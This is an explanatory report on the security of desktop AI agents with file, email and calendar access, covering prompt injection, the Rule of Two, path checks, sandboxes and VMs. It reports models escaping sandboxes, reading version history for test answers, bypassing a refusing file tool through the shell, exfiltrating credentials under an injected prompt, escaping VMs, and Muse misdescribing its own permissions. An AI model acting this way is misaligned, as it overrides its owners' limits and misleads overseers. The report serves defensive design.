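# Desktop AI agents with access to files, email and calendars: permissions, sandboxes and persistent memory

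## What desktop agents are and what can go wrong

A desktop AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to do everyday computer work for one person, using that person's files, email, calendar and online accounts. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies with text, an agent can open files, send messages and move meetings, often over dozens of steps and sometimes while its owner is away. Well-known examples are the open-source project OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots.

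The more a desktop agent can access, the more useful it can be and the more damage an accident can do. Engineers use the term *blast radius* for the most damage an agent could do with its access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, but the blast radius keeps growing as models become more capable and people give them more access.

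### One task, step by step

A freelance illustrator who keeps invoices as PDF files in one folder might ask an agent to match them against the inbox, remind anyone whose payment is late, and put the remaining due dates in the calendar.

An *agent loop* runs behind the chat window. It is an ordinary program that repeatedly sends text to the model, runs the operations specified in the model's output and returns the results. The text it sends, called the *context*, consists of the developer's standing instructions, the freelancer's request, a list of available tools and a record of the task so far. The model can only output text, so it reaches anything outside the conversation through a *tool call*, a structured request such as "list the files in Invoices". AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* explains that the model only generates the call, and application code carries it out.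 Most of the safety design in these products depends on this separation, because the code can check the call, prompt the owner about it or block it before it takes effect.

The first call lists the invoices. In Cowork, the user picks a *connected folder* that the agent may use, and the surrounding software should block requests for anything outside it. The loop adds the file names to the context and sends it all back to the model, which requests the first PDF, then the next. With forty invoices, the model may instead write a short script that extracts the amounts and dates, and have the loop run it. A carefully designed product runs that script in a *sandbox*, which is any enforced boundary that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic's developer documentation lists several kinds, from light restrictions that the operating system places on a program up to a *virtual machine* (VM), a simulated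 computer with its own operating system kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates the VM from the real computer, the host.

An email provider stores the user's mail, so the agent needs a *connector*, a link that lets it use an outside account. It may also use *MCP servers*, programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server can run on the user's machine or remotely, and Anthropic warns that the choice affects trust. A user can read the code of a local server and keep it at a fixed version, but the operator of a remote server can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it. Vetting a connector also doesn't vet the content that comes through it, so a trustworthy email connector will still deliver deceptive emails.

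Suppose the search finds one client who is three weeks late in paying and another who disputes a line item. The model drafts a reminder, calls the tool that sends it and creates the calendar entries. It may also save a note that the late client responds well to a friendly tone. The agent's *persistent memory* consists of notes, profiles and other state that survive a session and enter later ones. Next month the freelancer will not have to explain the client again, and the model's context will include text that the agent wrote, based partly on other people's emails.

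Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The agent detected the missed bill, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

Engineers often call the agent loop and the code around it the *harness*. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats models, system guardrails, harnesses and tools as separate layers with separate security practices. Two products that run the same model can therefore differ a great deal in safety.

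### From voice assistants to a computer per person

*nanoMuse* (Liu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) traces the history of desktop agents back to 2011 and assistants such as Siri, which answered a question and waited for the next. In 2023 AutoGPT let a model run in a loop unattended, and Open Interpreter let a model write and run code on the user's own computer. Later systems learned to operate a screen. Vendors then offered agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, that worked in a browser or computer hosted by the vendor and stopped when the task was done.

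Two open projects changed the pattern, Hermes Agent in July 2025 and OpenClaw in November 2025. OpenClaw runs continuously, remembers across sessions and takes messages through the chat apps its owner already uses. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* attributes part of its appeal to the agent having its own computer, either an always-on laptop or a rented server. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 330,000 stars for it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 for office workers who do not write code. Muse followed on 8 September and dots on 29 September. By then, Muse had drawn about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks, according to an estimate from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

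| Agent | Where it runs | What it reaches | What it remembers | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (November 2025) | The user's own computer, or a server the user controls | Files, command line, browser and other operating system functions; chat apps; add-on "skills" | Recent conversations, plus a long-term store of preferences and past interactions | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | The user's desktop, with code running in a local VM | Connected folders, plus any connectors and MCP servers the user adds | Anthropic's list for its agents: product memory, instruction files, connected folders, saved state of scheduled work | Anthropic |
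| Muse (8 September 2026) | One Linux VM per person in Meta's cloud | Email and other connected accounts, its own browser, a paired phone, a Mac through a companion app | Files about itself and its owner, an indexed bank of memories, a map of the people in the owner's life | Liu and colleagues |
| dots (29 September 2026) | One cloud computer per agent | More than 4,000 apps through plugins; the owner's laptop, with permission | Preferences learned from feedback; context that follows the agent from ChatGPT to Slack | Riley |

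The entry on Muse's memory is based on a copy of its production prompt that Liu and colleagues read. They point out that a prompt contains what the developers tell the agent, which closely but not exactly matches what the agent does.

The term "desktop agent" is now used loosely. OpenClaw is literally a desktop agent when it runs on a laptop, but Muse and dots run in a data centre and connect to the user's devices. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, a dot's computer stays separate from its owner's laptop until the owner explicitly lets the agent work on the laptop. In ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI agent, each new task on the desktop can run either locally, across the user's files and apps, or in the cloud.

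Moving the agent from the laptop to a cloud VM protects local files, since a mistaken delete command there cannot touch the photographs on the owner's hard disk. The inbox and calendar remain as exposed as before, because a cloud agent reaches them through connectors just as a local one does. The vendor also holds more of the owner's data. Muse's cloud computer, for example, stores the credentials for every service its owner connects. In *Introducing Muse*, Meta promised a version for later in 2026 that would be encrypted with a key only the owner has, so that Meta could not access it. The launch version evidently offered no such guarantee.

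### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by where the trouble starts: with the user, with the model or with an outsider.

Users can cause harm through an agent deliberately or carelessly. Anthropic's examples include asking the agent to bypass a check they find annoying or to run a destructive command they don't understand. The freelancer might connect an entire home directory because finding the right folder takes longer, or ask the agent to clean up "duplicates" that are really successive versions of a contract.

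Model misbehaviour covers harmful actions that nobody asked for. Much of it will be plain error, as when the model credits a payment to the wrong invoice and sends a stern reminder to a client who paid on time. More capable models make fewer such mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes a related problem at OpenAI. In the week it launched dots, the company held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding that it fell a little short of OpenAI's standard for keeping to its assigned task and permissions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played this down as slightly worse results on a few evaluations, but staying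 within authorization is most of what an owner needs from an agent with access to their inbox.

Outside attackers can target either the software or the model, and Meta's bug bounty for Muse has paid for reports of both kinds of attack. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* covers the company's November 2026 disclosure. About four months before launch, a researcher got past a faulty authentication check and could read both conversations and access tokens on Meta's test machines. This conventional break-in, which didn't require fooling the model, earned the largest award. A $90,000 award was for a web page that imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool, which led the agent to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says it has fixed both flaws.

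### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The imitation of the browsing tool is a case of *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads instructions placed in content and follows them as if they came from its user. Wang and colleagues list web pages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs among the places where these instructions can appear, and use the common term *indirect prompt injection* for such attacks.

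The weakness comes from how a language model takes its input. The agent loop converts the developer's rules, the freelancer's request, the text of an email and the output of a tool into tokens (words or fragments of words) and joins them in a single sequence. In the standard account of the consequence, the software developer Simon Willison writes that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from, because everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks*, 2025).

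Developers use special markers to label which parts of the sequence came from the user and which from a tool, and they train the model to treat those parts differently. Muse's prompt puts outside content between such markers and includes an instruction that nothing inside them can change the agent's task. But the markers are in the same sequence as the content, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them. It may treat text as trusted if the text resembles a trusted part of the sequence closely enough, which is roughly what happened with the fake browsing messages. Databases once had a similar problem with hostile text in web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data through separate channels, but current language models have no equivalent separation.

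The problem is harder because ordinary work is full of legitimate instructions. A client may write, "Please send reminders to our accounts department from now on," and the freelancer probably wants the agent to act on that. A thief could send the same request with a different address. Only the client has the authority to give that instruction, but the agent can tell little about a sender's authority from the wording.

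### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If an agent may at some point obey a stranger, the next thing to ask is what it could do for that stranger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- "access to your private data";
- "exposure to untrusted content", meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model;
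- some means to "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data".

Each of these capabilities is harmless enough alone. An agent that reads hostile email but can't send anything out has no way to leak what it finds. An agent that never sees hostile text has no attacker to send data to, though it could still leak data by mistake.

Meta turned the idea into a design rule four months later. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, agents "must satisfy no more than two of the following three properties within a session". The freelancer's agent has all three:

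- **A, it can "process untrustworthy inputs".** Anyone who knows the freelancer's address can put text in the inbox, and the PDFs may include documents that clients sent.
- **B, it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data".** The invoices hold bank details and prices. The inbox holds a good deal more, often including password resets for other accounts.
- **C, it can "change state or communicate externally".** The agent sends reminders and writes to the calendar.

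The same facts satisfy Willison's conditions, since a reminder email is an outgoing channel. Willison's conditions concern data theft, whereas property C in Meta's rule also covers changes of state. An agent that reads strangers' email and can delete invoices therefore violates Meta's rule even if it cannot send anything out.

If a task requires an agent to combine all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision "via human-in-the-loop approval or another reliable means of validation". A new session here means one that starts with a fresh context window.

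Meta works through the options for a hypothetical Email-Bot similar to the freelancer's agent. Removing A means reading mail only from trusted senders. That would help the freelancer somewhat, but new clients write from unknown addresses and attackers take over known ones. Removing B would leave the agent with no invoices to match. Removing C is the practical choice. The agent can still read everything and draft the reminders, but either a person checks each draft before it goes out or the agent may write only to trusted recipients. OpenAI similarly limits dots when nobody has given them a task. They may look through the owner's apps for ways to help, but their connections are read-only, so they cannot send messages or change anything.

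Outgoing channels are easy to overlook when applying the rule. A request for a web page can carry data in the address, which is why the travel assistant in Meta's example may not visit addresses it has constructed. A calendar entry with guests sends an invitation, which can also carry data out.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is poorly suited to background work, because nobody is there to approve actions. Its definition of a session also does not account for persistent memory. *Memory poisoning* means getting false or hostile content stored in persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. When an agent loads such content, a new session with no apparent source of untrusted text may still contain some from an earlier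 one.

### Lowering the odds and limiting the reach

Some protections in a desktop agent are probabilistic, meaning they make a bad action less likely but still let some attacks through. Developers train the model to treat instructions in email with caution, repeat the warning in its prompt, and check what it reads and does with a *classifier*, a model that labels text or actions as safe or suspicious.

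Anthropic gives figures for one of its 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.7, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It was about 0.1% for single attempts. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, they succeeded around 5–6% of the time. The first number is impressive, but an inbox accepts as many messages as an attacker cares to send, so the second is probably the better guide for the freelancer. (Even that comparison is loose: someone who emails a stranger's agent may get less feedback than an attacker in a test.)

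Other controls limit what a bad action can reach, regardless of what led the model to take it. Two examples are a VM and the boundary around a connected folder. An *egress control* is a rule on which network destinations a program may send data to. A *surrogate credential* is a stand-in token that the agent holds, which other software exchanges for the real secret outside the agent's reach. Ordinary code enforces all of these controls, so a persuasive email can't change them. Liu and colleagues distinguish probabilistic layers, which reduce how often someone persuades the agent, from deterministic layers, which limit what a persuaded agent can do.

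An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the second kind matters. A researcher on an internal attack team emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee ran it in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt contained instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The classifiers had little to detect because the request had come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and the file system would have stopped the attack.

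An enforced control must be somewhere the agent cannot alter it. Microsoft tells developers that a prompt cannot guarantee behaviour, and that a single tool call could bypass a control inside the environment the agent can influence. Meta also put controls outside the agent's reach when it built Muse. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the engineers assumed the agent may be under attack. They confined it to a container within its VM, kept real credentials away from it and routed its interactions with the outside world through the Sentinel, a separate permission service that the agent cannot override.

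Enforcement can fail too. A faulty rule fails every time someone exploits it, as Meta's authentication check did. Anthropic reports that the mature components in its products, such as the hypervisor, have been dependable, and that the failure was in a network filter its own engineers had written. Permissions and sandboxes also can't check whether an allowed action is correct. If the agent may write to clients, no folder permission or VM can block only the reminders that demand money already paid. A compromised Cowork could still damage everything in the connected folder.

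Approval prompts combine the two kinds of control. Code stops the agent from sending the reminder until someone clicks to approve it, but the decision to approve depends on the judgment of a person who may be tired or in a hurry. A *standing permission* is an approval, such as "always allow", that also covers later actions, so the agent can take them without pausing for review.

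## Access to files and folders

The freelancer's agent needs access to one folder of invoices and very little else on the disk. Connecting that folder takes a few clicks, but restricting the agent to it is harder because the model requests files by name, and a name that appears to refer to a file inside the folder can lead to one outside it.

### How software checks a file request

Suppose the freelancer is called Ana and the folder is `/Users/ana/Invoices`. A well-built agent handles a request in this order:

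1. Ana connects the folder, usually through a folder picker, and the software records its location as an allowed root.
2. The model outputs a tool call with an operation and a path, such as "read `/Users/ana/Invoices/march/017.pdf`".
3. The software resolves the path, which means working out where on the disk it really leads. It follows any links and works through any `..`, which stands for "go up one folder".
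4. It compares the resolved path with the allowed root.
5. If the file is inside, the software checks whether Ana permits this kind of operation there. It then either carries out the operation or returns a refusal, which the agent loop adds to the context.

The software must resolve the path before comparing it because of *symbolic links*, small files that point to another location and that the operating system normally follows automatically. Suppose Ana has put a link called `tax` in the invoice folder as a shortcut to `/Users/ana/Private/Tax`, and the model requests `/Users/ana/Invoices/tax/2025.pdf`.

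| Order of work | Path the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare, then resolve | `/Users/ana/Invoices/tax/2025.pdf` | The path seems to be inside the folder, so the request passes, and the operating system opens the private tax file |
| Resolve, then compare | `/Users/ana/Private/Tax/2025.pdf` | The path is outside the folder, so the software refuses |

Anthropic warns other developers about this mistake. Ana made the link for convenience, but a hostile one could arrive in a downloaded archive.

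A check on the resolved path can still fail. `/Users/ana/Invoices-old` begins with the same characters as the allowed root but is outside it, so the software has to compare the paths folder by folder. Another program could also swap a file for a link after the check but before the file is opened, so careful software checks the file it has opened.

### Modes and allowlists

Cowork has three modes for a connected folder. In read-only mode, the agent can open files but can't change, add or remove any. In read-write mode, it can do all of these. In read-write without delete, it can create and edit files but not remove them. Ana might choose read-only for signed contracts. For the invoices, she might block only deletion, since the agent has to save notes on payments there but doesn't need to delete anything.

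Blocking deletion would stop the agent from deleting old contract versions as "duplicates". But the agent could still save a bad edit over the only good copy, which can lose just as much work if there is no backup. Every mode also lets the agent read files, so a hijacked agent could still leak a read-only contract.

In a company, administrators can limit which folders employees may connect. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes these limits for an edition of Claude Desktop that organisations configure centrally. If administrators leave the list of allowed folders unset, employees can connect any folder their account can open. If they list some folders, employees can connect only folders inside those. An empty list blocks every folder, and the agent can then create files only in its own scratch space. The software resolves each path before checking it against the list, so links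 and `..` do not lead out of a listed folder.

In the current version, each listed folder can also have its own access mode. An employee might have a personal working folder that the agent can fully access and a shared reference folder that it can only read. Anthropic advises administrators not to list the home folder, which contains the SSH keys that log a user in to other machines and the startup files that run whenever a command line opens. Read-only mode wouldn't protect the keys, because Claude can read every listed folder. The home folder often contains cloud credentials too, including the file that the agent sent out in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

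Allowlists are a coarse control because, inside a connected read-write folder, the agent can read and change every file that the user's own account can. This matters most on a shared drive, where a mistake also damages colleagues' work. On Windows, the user must attach a network drive through the folder picker because the agent cannot do it alone, and Anthropic treats this requirement as a security boundary.

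### How a shell gets around the check

The path check described above is part of the agent's file tool. Many agents also have a *shell*, a program that runs text commands, and those commands can open files directly, which bypasses the check.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents have taken on the work of an operating system without its internal protections, so whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. The title refers to ring 0, the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of an operating system runs. The researchers tested this argument on three programming agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They judged that agents lack 65 of 116 mechanisms found in operating system textbooks and have a true equivalent of only 11.

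In the file test, each agent ran in a fresh container with no internet access, and the result was judged by inspecting the container instead of relying on the tools' output. In one set of runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which shows what the software blocks regardless of the model's behavior. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the working folder even in "bypass" mode, the most permissive setting, and it handled links and `..` correctly. The file tools of Codex CLI and Claude Code did not refuse. In their stricter modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code relies on an approval prompt. In bypass mode, a shell command reached the same location outside the working folder under all three agents.

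The researchers then let a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, choose its own actions. In all five runs with Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved. The model received the refusal as text and found another way to finish the task. Five runs are few, and Li and colleagues note that the 95% confidence interval extends down to 57%. For a security boundary, though, the exact rate matters less than the fact that the model can still write the file through the shell.

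Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, but this didn't narrow access either. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder if and only if its parent could.

The remedy is to restrict the whole process, so that the operating system applies the same rule to the file tool, the shell and anything the shell starts. Li and colleagues use James Anderson's three criteria from 1972 for a trustworthy access check: it must cover every access, the program it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough to verify. They judge that a sandbox on the host meets all three, while a line in the prompt such as "please stay in this directory" meets none. A path check in a single tool is at least outside the model, but it fails the first criterion if the agent can open files another way.

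Cowork runs shell commands in a VM that contains little besides the connected folders. Anthropic's desktop app also offers Code sessions for programmers, where the same allowlist protects less. If the sandbox for those sessions is available, shell commands can change files only in the listed folders and some temporary locations, but they can still read files elsewhere unless an administrator hides them. On Windows, or on a machine that lacks the sandbox's required components, the allowlist doesn't confine shell commands. An administrator can at most require the user's approval there for commands that Claude Code recognises as reading outside the working folders, or that it cannot analyse.

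*AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) describes three profiles in OpenClaw's Windows setup. "Read-only" lets the agent see the screen and device information but not run commands. "Standard" adds file editing and shell commands, and "Full access" adds the camera, location and browser control. An owner who picks Standard so that the agent can edit documents therefore also lets it run shell commands, unless they switch that capability off separately.

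### Settings inside a folder that ran too early

A folder can contain settings for the agent as well as documents. Claude Code looks for a settings file in each project, and that file can define *hooks*, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Before working in a new project, Claude Code prompts the user to confirm whether they trust the folder.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review someone's changes. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before displaying the trust prompt, so a hook written by a stranger ran immediately. In the other two cases, the program also processed material from the folder before the user had answered. An attacker didn't need to fool the model, because the program's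 ordinary startup code triggered the attack.

Each time, Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads or runs anything in the project's configuration. The company advises other developers to be as suspicious of opening a project or loading its settings as they would be of a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's machine.

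The prompt now comes at the right moment, but the user still has to judge a folder they may not have examined, and a trusted folder can change later. In the tests by Li and colleagues, all three programming agents could overwrite their own settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in its automatic-edit mode. The researchers did not test whether the agents then adopted the changes. Even so, it seems sensible to give agents read-only access to such files.

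### What Full Disk Access exposes

The operating system has its own rules about which apps may open which files. Since version 10.15, macOS has required an app to get the user's consent before it opens files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. According to Apple's release notes, quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026), the current major version, macOS 27, denies an app access to another developer's data by default instead of showing a prompt as before. The user can change this in the settings.

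*Full Disk Access* is the broad exception to these controls. Shivam explains that it gives an app access to all files on the computer, including Time Machine backups, some administrative settings, and the data of Mail, Messages and Safari. An app cannot grant itself this access, so the user has to turn it on in System Settings.

Apple introduced Full Disk Access with backup programs in mind. A backup program copies a private message without interpreting it, whereas an agent can read the message, draw conclusions and act on them. The desktop apps for OpenClaw, Muse and dots often encourage users to grant this permission, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*.

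### The dispute over Muse and a columnist's messages

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., was testing Meta's AI agent Muse on an iPhone and a Mac mini. After Aten texted a podcast co-host about the new iPhone 18 Pro and the decision to keep last year's model, Muse suggested the subject for an article. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that when Aten asked how it knew, Muse replied that its Mac app read incoming notifications and that it had no access to chat histories. Aten then found that the app was copying the local Messages database and had reached row 187,462. Aten said that Full Disk Access had been off.

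Meta denied that this was possible, saying that Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and Muse's own Messages connector, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said that even a bug in the app could not bypass these protections, and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong. According to Heer's *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (2026), Aten replied that he had explicitly declined the connector and later found it enabled in Muse's settings.

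Reece (2026), an independent developer, tested part of this in *Muse privacy and trust* by adding code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox. The app tried to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. Reece then tried to reach the database by controlling another app that might have the permission, and macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably doesn't read messages without permission, but conceded that nobody can now reconstruct what happened on Aten's machine.

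The test makes it likely that Full Disk Access was on, whether or not Aten remembered granting it, but it has no bearing on the connector. Apple's software enforces Full Disk Access, while the connector's switch belongs to Meta's app, where a bug could presumably turn it on. Singleton's assurance is therefore much stronger for Full Disk Access than for the connector. Aten's complaint about the connector remains unresolved, and macOS keeps no record for users of what an app did with its access. Such a record might have settled the matter. Both sides agree that Muse's own explanation was false, so an owner shouldn't treat an agent's description of its permissions as evidence.

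### Apple's new controls and Google's unreleased setting

On 2 October, days after the dispute, Apple told developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. It promised that granting the permission would require "very explicit user action", and said the risks would grow as agents became more autonomous. Apple didn't name Muse. Engadget also quotes a concern that, with communication apps, this access can compromise the privacy of the people a user talks to. Aten's co-host, for example, had never been offered a choice about Muse.

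The new controls appeared in November in the second beta of macOS 27.3. Someone who turns on Full Disk Access now sees a screen that begins "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from", followed by the app's name. The user must then review what the app will be able to do, which, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, includes reading, changing, deleting and exporting all data and viewing recently deleted photos. The process also encourages users to grant access to specific folders instead.

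Apple changed a second permission. In macOS 27.2, a single setting lets an app read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control other apps. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that the beta splits it into one setting for assistive technology and another, System & App Protection Override, for automation. Under the second, a user can let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, or make it ask each time. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another. Some testers want to hide it, and Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) quotes one who found it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved.

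The changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it, and its owner may never see the warning. Developers of backup and assistive apps can also apply for exemptions that preserve the old behaviour in new installations.

These controls are still in beta. Apple released the third public beta on 1 December, as reported in MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026), and the press expects the final version later that month. The third beta removed hidden switches that let testers turn off some of the protections, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*. It also made granting access slightly easier by listing the apps that had recently requested it.

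Google seems to have been preparing a much broader option for its Gemini app. ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access* reported in October that the news site TestingCatalog had found an unreleased setting for the Mac version. It would let Gemini read, change or delete files anywhere on the computer, including files outside connected folders and files belonging to other people. Gemini could also act through apps such as Mail and Messages without asking each time. It would still ask permission before buying something, creating an account, accepting legal terms or changing sensitive information about the user, but the listed exceptions don't include deleting files.

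Google had not enabled the setting when ITPro reported on it, and no release has been reported since. In November the company launched a feature that lets Gemini operate Mac apps. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* promises that users choose which apps Gemini can access and approve key actions. Infobae's *Gemini de Google ya puede manejar una Mac* (2026) reports that Google's help page still limits Gemini to connected folders. The page warns that Gemini may permanently delete or share files, although Google designed it to ask first. It also advises against connecting folders that sync to a public cloud. If Google releases the broader setting, macOS should still block protected data such as the Messages database until the user also grants Full Disk Access, as it did in Reece's test.

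### Broad access or narrow folders

Restricting an agent to a few folders makes it less useful for finding files. People often ask an agent to find a document, such as last spring's contract, because they don't know where it is. If the agent has to request access to every folder it might need, the owner will get many prompts and will probably read each one less carefully.

Mac developers make a related case for broad access. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026) writes that all but one of his apps use Full Disk Access, mostly to work around missing or faulty features in macOS. His spam filter needs the user's mail but not their text messages or browsing history, and macOS offers no permission limited to mail. Heer grants Full Disk Access to disk utilities and a command-line app to avoid constant requests, and worries that Apple might eventually reserve it for backup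 software.

These are good arguments for more precise permissions, but much weaker ones for giving an agent access to the whole disk. A spam filter runs fixed code for a known purpose, whereas an agent's actions depend partly on the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers. For most people, connecting a few folders is the better default, because they can add another in seconds when a task needs it but can't undo the leak of their message history.

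Apple may be working on something closer to what Tsai wants. The first macOS 27.3 beta contained unfinished code for a feature called Private Folders, which might let users approve access to one protected location at a time. It is unclear whether the feature would cover the folder that holds iMessage conversations, or whether Apple will release it, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*. Microsoft is developing a different approach for Windows, in which an agent runs under its own limited user account and receives only the resources its owner provides. The operating system applies an account's limits to every program run under it, so a shell started from that account should face the same restrictions as the file tool.

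Some owners instead give an agent full access to a separate computer, a practice that has contributed to shortages of the Mac mini this year. The approach works only if the separate computer holds little of value, and signing in to a personal account can quickly fill it with private data. Aten kept a Mac mini specifically for testing agents, but its Messages database had more than 187,000 rows.

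## Virtual machines and containers

Running an agent on a second Mac protects the owner's files because the agent's programs run on different hardware. Virtual machines and containers provide a similar separation on the owner's existing computer or on a vendor's server. They differ in how much the agent's programs still share with the rest of the machine, which matters because attackers usually escape through something shared.

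### Which kernel the agent's programs use

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and network connections, and other programs access these through requests called *system calls*. If every program on a machine uses the same kernel, one serious flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

| Sandbox | Kernel that the agent's programs use | What an attacker must defeat to get out | Example |
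|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | The sandbox's rules, or the host's kernel | Claude Code on macOS and Linux |
| Container | The host's, with a separate file system and process list | The separation that the kernel enforces, or the kernel itself | Muse's agent |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | gVisor, then the host's kernel | Code that Claude runs for chats on claude.ai |
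| Virtual machine | Its own | The hypervisor and simulated devices, or something the host shares with the VM | Cowork's local sessions |

A process sandbox is the lightest of these. Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, commands can read files and write inside the project folder but can't use the network. Anthropic reports that adding this sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, because most sandboxed commands could run without one. But any command the rules fail to cover can still reach the rest of the computer. Users can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, a guide for US government customers.

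Programs in a container can't refer to most of the host's files, because those files don't appear in the container's file system. But the programs still make system calls to the host's kernel, and researchers keep finding old flaws in that kernel. In July 2026, the research company Nebula Security published one called GhostLock. It had been in every major Linux distribution since 2011, and a program could trigger it without special privileges.

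In a VM, the same flaw would give an attacker control of only the kernel of the *guest*, the system inside the VM. An attacker with guest *root*, the account with full control of the guest, would still have to escape the VM to reach the host.

Escaping from a VM to its host has become easier. In August 2026 a researcher at a security firm asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from an ordinary VM on a Linux computer. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) counts three escapes, although the first crashed the host before the attack finished. After each one, the researcher updated the software and the model found other flaws, eventually including some that the developers didn't know about. Each feature that links a VM to its host, such as networking or a display, gives an attacker more code to search. When the model was tested against Firecracker,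 a VM system with very few such features, it crashed the host again but didn't escape.

Cowork uses Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, and matching invoices doesn't require a model to spend twelve hours looking for a way out of the VM. Still, running an agent in a VM provides weaker assurance than it did a year earlier.

A security boundary's *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. AI Engineer recommends that sandbox designers list these components. For a VM, the list should be short, with the hypervisor at the top, and should not include the guest's kernel. In the version of Cowork that researchers broke in July 2026, the boundary also depended on the guest's kernel.

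### Cowork's first design: the whole agent in a VM

Anthropic chose a VM for Cowork because it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on users judging whether a shell command in an approval prompt is safe. A programmer can usually judge this, but Cowork's users include people such as illustrators, who can't be expected to.

When Cowork launched in January 2026, the agent loop, the shell and the local MCP servers ran in a Linux VM on the user's computer. The agent ran as an ordinary Linux user. The host shared the connected folder and a settings folder with the VM, and kept the user's credentials in its own keychain. Anthropic points out that this design had an advantage over Claude Code because no program outside the VM had the authority to exempt a command from running inside it. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and a persuasive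 injected instruction or a careless click can get that program to make an exception.

Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. Two work from outside the guest's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent became root inside the VM, but root could turn off the other four, which depend on the guest. The hypervisor must be one of the two outside mechanisms. The other may be *vsock*, the channel between the VM and the host, which Anthropic also names as part of the boundary. The four that depend on the guest presumably include the restrictions on system calls and the separate user account for each session.

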